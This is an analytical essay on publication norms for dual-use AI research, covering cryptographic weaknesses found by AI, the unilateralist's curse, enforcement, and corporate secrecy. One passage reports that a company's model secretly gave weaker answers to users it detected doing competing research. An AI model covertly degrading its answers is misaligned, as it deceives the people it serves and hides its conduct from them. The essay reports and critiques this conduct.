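Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing discovery itself. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, especially when defenders need time. People trust ciphers because researchers have attacked them for decades and failed, and no country or small group of companies can keep mathematics to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay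 in their joint statement.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, and she discloses this interest. Such software usually relies on lattices, so she has a commercial reason to want the public to stay calm about them. HAWK still supports her argument well, because an AI model found a weakness that two years of expert review had missed, and found it before anyone depended on the scheme. If Anthropic had not looked, people might have discovered the weakness only after installing HAWK in millions of devices.

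The case for state involvement starts from a gap in coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in Firefox can report it to Mozilla, but nobody owns the mathematics behind RSA. Someone has to decide whom to tell, brief allied governments and order military networks to switch encryption, and a company cannot do most of this. The NSA also has code-breakers who can judge how serious a weakness is. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the companies' work and finish it. A stolen method would be worse than an undiscovered one, and the companies largely oversee their own security.

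The NSA also has a reason to leave weaknesses unfixed, because it reads foreign communications. In the 1970s it withheld differential cryptanalysis partly to preserve its ability to do so. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it had put a back door into a random-number generator standardised by NIST. This time it has urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which is evidence of good faith. But VandeHei compares its wider, largely hidden influence over unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime", and nobody outside the government can tell how it weighs defence against espionage. Under the 1981 scheme, an author who disagreed could at least turn to an outside committee and had the right to publish anyway.

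Goldwasser and the officials may disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. Defenders need to know that a weakness exists and roughly how serious it is, which is enough to justify replacing a system. If a company then develops the weakness into a practical attack, defenders gain much less from that further work, while a thief would gain a great deal. It would therefore be reasonable to keep searching for weaknesses while restricting work that makes a known one easier to exploit, at least until most users have switched to a replacement.

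Even a strict pause in America would probably provide much less time than the 16 years that IBM and the NSA had. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately within a few months, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in mathematics, as they do in cyber capabilities, other people may have the tools to find these weaknesses in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their own systems by mid-2027, but a hospital whose scanners cannot take a software update may need much longer.

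## Why a fragmented field struggles to share norms

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on what to say about the cryptographic weaknesses because, as far as anyone knows, only they and a few governments had the details. Dozens of groups in several countries might think of a better way to clone voices, which would make agreement harder. In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute blamed the shortage of publication norms on the field's fragmentation among people with different funders, incentives, venues and laws.

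### Who does AI research

Universities write most of the papers, but companies build most of the important models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, more than double the number in 2013. For models, it uses a list of "notable" models chosen by the research group Epoch AI for reasons such as advances in performance, historical importance or frequent citation.

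| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 68% | 1 |
| Companies | 11% | 87 |
| China | 18% | 30 |
| United States | 7% | 50 |
| Europe | 11% | 2 |

The figures for universities and companies exclude papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown. The national figures include them. Because 39% of papers have no known country, the true national shares are probably higher.

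About 124,000 of the papers appeared in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv, where authors post work without peer review. A rule adopted by every AI conference would cover only about a quarter of the papers. It would probably cover a larger share of the influential ones, and some of the repository papers will appear at conferences later.

Young companies hardly take part in this system. In 2015, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed work behind Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. His team's 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, examines all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding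 author (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*).

Together, the 317 companies had produced 2,077 papers, though more than half had produced none. They produced about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, argues that the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work. Most companies do poorly by that standard too. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Companies that rarely submit papers are unlikely to publish something dangerous in a journal by accident, but journals and conferences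 have little influence over them.

### What each group gains

An academic who withholds a paper gives up what universities reward most. Publishing can also lead to a job in industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were an estimated 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. Young researchers therefore lose the most by withholding papers, as Leo Szilard recognised in 1940 when he suggested topping up young physicists' salaries.

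Start-ups have less reason to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told 许 that a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it, whereas an AI company gets little in return for disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays to use it.

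Large companies once had a stronger reason to publish, because promising academics that they could keep publishing helped recruit them from universities. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, leading companies began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret.

Developers of open-weight models give away what their rivals sell. Supporters of these models like that no single company can control who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Many academics also depend on the models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research".

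Governments want discoveries that their own companies and armed forces can use but rivals cannot. They also want customers and allies to adopt their country's technology, which gives them a reason to share it. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the output of another developer's model. The US trade representative calls this a form of theft.

A single rule would therefore cost some developers far more than others. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would cost a company that sells access to closed models almost nothing, and might even win it customers, but it could put an open-weight developer out of business.

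### The chance that somebody publishes

Suppose *n* groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently decides to publish it with probability *p*. The chance that none of them publishes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each group independently has a 5% chance of publishing a finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 23% for five groups and 92% for 50. To lower the risk for 50 groups to 23%, each would have to reduce its own chance of publishing to about 0.5%.

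A norm that persuades most of the field can still leave a substantial risk of publication. If 50 groups each have an independent 5% chance of publishing a finding, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Stopping 40 of them from ever publishing would only reduce that to 40%. Repeated decisions also raise the risk. If five groups reconsider every year for ten years, they make 50 decisions, and if each carries the same independent 5% chance of publication, the risk is again 92%.

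These figures hold only if the groups decide independently, which they usually do not. Groups that consult the same experts or follow the same guidelines tend to decide alike. If all 50 always made the same choice, the chance of publication would be only 5%. A shared norm can therefore help even if it makes no group more cautious on average.

The formula also gives every group the same *p*, which tends to make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose 49 groups would never publish and one has a 90% chance of doing so. The average is 1.8%, for which the formula gives a risk of 60%, but the true risk is 90%. Talking to that one group would be more useful than holding another workshop for the other 49.

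### The unilateralist's curse

Groups may publish dangerous results even if they all want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare the problem to an auction. Bidders can only guess what an item is worth, and the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated its value. Similarly, when any of several groups can publish a result, the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

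In their model, each group estimates publication's value to the world, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so publication does more harm than good, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly publish 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. The average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to −1, but each group acts on its own estimate.

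Counting the groups is harder in practice than in the model. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a small elite. Anyone else able to reconstruct the secret could also have chosen to publish it, whatever the governments decided.

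Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups discuss their reasons before acting, although that may require sharing the dangerous information. A group can also demand stronger evidence when it knows others could act. In one version of the model, it should publish only if its estimate of the value of publishing exceeds 0.54 when two groups could publish, or 1 when four could. The simplest way to apply this is for a group to imagine that it alone favours publication and ask what the others might have noticed.

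AI researchers deciding whether to publish a dual-use finding often can't tell whether anyone else has faced the same decision. If nobody has published the result, other groups may have found it and judged it too dangerous to publish, or they may never have found it. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-2.

Groups could instead let someone else decide. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that even a rule letting the tallest person choose would remove the bias, although nobody would accept it. They prefer deferring to existing institutions, and cite a group of journals that agreed to screen papers for potential misuse after two studies in the early 2000s raised fears about biological weapons.

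Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group would decide and useful work would stay unpublished. A conference can avoid both problems by letting any reviewer request a closer look but leaving the final decision to a panel.

### Is the curse as bad as it looks?

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, accepted the mathematics but thought institutions usually keep the problem under control. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he imagines a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. The curse matters most where there are no such checks, which he thought likely for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies.

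His argument fits hosted models, which a company can still correct after release, better than published weights, which leave no later chance to catch a mistake.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Unilateral disclosure has certainly done good, as when the full disclosure of software flaws shamed companies into fixing them. But those flaws could be patched, and one group's mistake is much harder to correct when it discloses a result that has no remedy.

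The model also leaves out self-interest. An academic who needs a job or a company that needs users has a reason to judge a result safe. These motives push many estimates in the same direction, so the average might be wrong too.

### How much time restraint buys

Even if the group that finds a result withholds it, a rival may rediscover and publish it. Suppose each rival needs five years on average, works independently and is equally likely to succeed in any month. With *n* rivals, the first succeeds after an average of 5/*n* years. Withholding the result therefore delays publication by an average of five years if there is one rival, but only three months if there are 20.

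The following table applies the three models to fields of different sizes.

| Groups (or rivals, in the last column) | Chance that somebody publishes, if each has a 5% chance | Chance that somebody misjudges a harmful result as safe | Average time until the first rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 5 years |
| 5 | 23% | 58% | 1 year |
| 20 | 64% | 97% | 3 months |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% | 5 weeks |

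The delays are the least certain figures because they depend on a lucky rival being able to succeed in the first few weeks. If every rival needed between four and six years, the first of 20 would still take about four. Most research probably falls between these cases, since some steps need only a good idea and others need months of work. Rivals may also speed up together when they get better tools or learn that something is possible, as they did after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

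The delay depends only on rivals who would publish or misuse what they find. If 16 of the 20 agreed to hold back, the wait before any rival published or misused the result would rise from three months to 15. That might be enough time to warn banks about a new kind of fraud and help them change their procedures. So a norm can be worth having even if it doesn't reach everyone, provided somebody uses the extra time. But it will not slow down criminals who rediscover the result on their own.

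### Who could enforce a rule

No organisation has authority over the whole field, and researchers can get around each of the possible enforcers.

| Enforcer | Whom it can reach | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Researchers who depend on their grants | Find company money or a foreign funder |
| Conferences and journals | Authors who want a recognised publication | Post a preprint or announce the result online |
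| Employers | Their own staff, before anything is public | Change jobs, or repeat the work elsewhere |
| Hosting sites | Anyone who shares code or weights through them | Use another site or an existing copy |
| Governments | People and companies subject to their laws | Work, publish or download abroad |

Funders can act earliest. NIH kept the Asilomar precautions in force by making them a condition of its grants. But companies fund most notable AI models themselves, and a university researcher who dislikes a funder's rule may also have job offers from industry.

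Conferences and journals are losing some influence even over researchers who care about recognition. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet rather than a preprint that he had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Mathematicians had checked the result and were writing about it within a day, and the tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July, according to *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026). A tweet was a reasonable place for this result because it was harmless and easy to verify. But the episode shows that a researcher can now get the field's attention without an editor or reviewer, and could do the same with a dangerous result.

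Employers are better placed, since they can review work before anyone outside knows it exists. But they have a financial interest in the outcome, and they have no authority over a rival that finds the same thing.

A hosting site can remove a model quickly, and one site's rule can affect many developers. Stanford HAI found that the number of models uploaded to Hugging Face each year more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. But removal works only if it happens before people make copies. Microsoft took down the code for VibeVoice after 11 days, which was too late.

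Governments have the most power, but they can use it clumsily. In June 2026 the United States required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the country. In response, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for everyone. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Andrew Ng (2026) writes that officials in many capitals then began discussing how to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. Ng, who once led a Google AI team, favours open research and opposed the controls, so he may be inclined to emphasise this reaction. If he is right, strict enforcement by one country could encourage others to build their own models, and any later agreement would have to include more groups.

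### AI compared with older fields

The earlier cases suggest how much these structural differences matter.

| | Fission, 1940 | Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Cryptography, around 1980 | AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | A few laboratories | Two with the disputed results | A growing number of universities and companies | About 20 developers of notable models, and thousands of groups writing papers |
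| Main funder | Universities, then the US government | The US government | Governments and companies | Companies for models, mostly public and university money for papers |
| Venues | Mostly one American journal | Two journals | Conferences and journals | Journals, conferences, preprints, company websites and hosting sites |
| Legal power over publication | Voluntary at first, with a secrecy law from 1946 | Requests in the US, an export licence in the Netherlands | Patent secrecy orders and disputed export rules | Export controls on some models, but little power over papers |

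AI differs most from fission research in 1940, the only one of these fields where scientists built their own effective system of restraint. Nobody in AI has the influence over publication that Gregory Breit had over American physics journals.

Having only a few research groups is not enough to keep dangerous details private. The details of the flu research were published within months, partly because nobody had a way to share them privately with the people abroad who needed them. AI developers have the same problem when they want to help defenders abroad prepare for a danger without making it public.

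Cryptography's history is closer to AI's. The internet and the spread of research abroad gradually weakened the NSA's voluntary review, whereas AI was already an international, online field when its researchers began to discuss restraint.

### Could a few companies agree?

The most capable models come from far fewer groups than the 258,000 papers do. Five companies (OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI) made 54 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Their chief executives could negotiate an agreement in a single meeting, and five groups are much more likely to reach one than 50.

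The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating an industry standards body. But Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). All three companies in the talks are American, so even a successful agreement would have left out Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

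Even companies that want rules disagree about what the rules should require. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those requirements, according to Axios.

Competition law may also make companies cautious. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an exemption from antitrust law, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company would not wait for one.

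These are only allegations, and they concern the speed of development. A narrow agreement to withhold instructions for a weapon would probably be easier to defend, since software companies have coordinated how they disclose flaws for decades. The suit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage informal promises and to ask the government for explicit permission.

An agreement would also need the public's trust, but Olson writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates from within it. If the companies that profit most from closed models announced that nobody should publish certain research, many people would suspect them of acting as a cartel.

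The larger difficulty is that a lead in AI does not last. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber capabilities, and cheaper training lets more groups build capable models. Training the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about 2,500 times as much as training the smallest version of GPT-2 in 2024, although the students' copy had only about 12 times as many parameters.

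Careful work on training data can also replace some computing power. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, including a difficult school mathematics competition. That is generous, since the institute's own chart shows a score of 78% in the competition for the closely related Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. But many misuses do not require the best model available.

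The largest training runs are likely to remain expensive. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the leading companies keep using more of it. The same growth makes earlier large runs easier to repeat. If capacity kept growing at that rate, a run that once needed 1% of the world's capacity would need about 0.03% three years later, even with no improvement in methods.

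An agreement among the leaders could therefore work for a capability that only they have, roughly until others develop it. It would do little about research that doesn't need a leading model. The drug-discovery company of 2021, for example, needed only its own server and would not have been invited to join such an agreement.

### Safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy

Companies that cite safety when they withhold research often protect their profits at the same time. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says tighter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead shield large companies from competitors. Axios notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from such scrutiny.

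Ng makes a similar accusation about Fable 5. He accepts Anthropic's limits on using the model for hacking or biological weapons, but objects that the company also restricted its use for building competing language models. At first Anthropic secretly weakened its answers to people it detected doing such research. After a backlash it agreed to tell users when it did this, but kept the restriction. Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for others to make these advances. It may sincerely believe this, since a company that fears rapid progress has reason to fear it among its rivals. But Anthropic was still doing the same kind of research, so the restriction gave it an advantage whether or not it made anyone safer.

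In other cases, companies barely mention safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or findings that made Google's Gemini models look bad. If their account is right, DeepMind was using its review mainly to protect its business. A six-month delay could also serve public safety if the company used the time to warn defenders, so outsiders cannot judge its motives from the length of the delay.

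The dispute over outside evaluators is more serious because it concerns information about the risks themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time.

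On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have moved on from this position in its talks with some evaluators (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

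The episode shows that the companies' business interests can limit what the public learns about safety. It does not show them using safety as a pretext, since they gave commercial reasons for these demands. A source familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that judging a model's risk sometimes requires details the company regards as crucial intellectual property. For instance, information about how a model was trained might explain why it deceives its users and also help a rival build a better one.

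A genuine safety reason should at least affect what a company withholds. A company worried about misuse would reveal that a danger exists but hide the details that help attackers, and would share more with people able to defend against it. It would have no safety reason to hide an embarrassing test result that is useless to an attacker. This test is imperfect because some facts are useful to both rivals and attackers. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest models. Those facts might help another developer build a dangerous model, but they would help a competitor at least as much.

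An outside body could make the distinction better if it saw the withheld material and published a reason for each cut without revealing the details. The nonprofit that holds the protein-design data already gives unsuccessful applicants reasons for its decisions. A body that judged AI companies would have to be independent of them, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.
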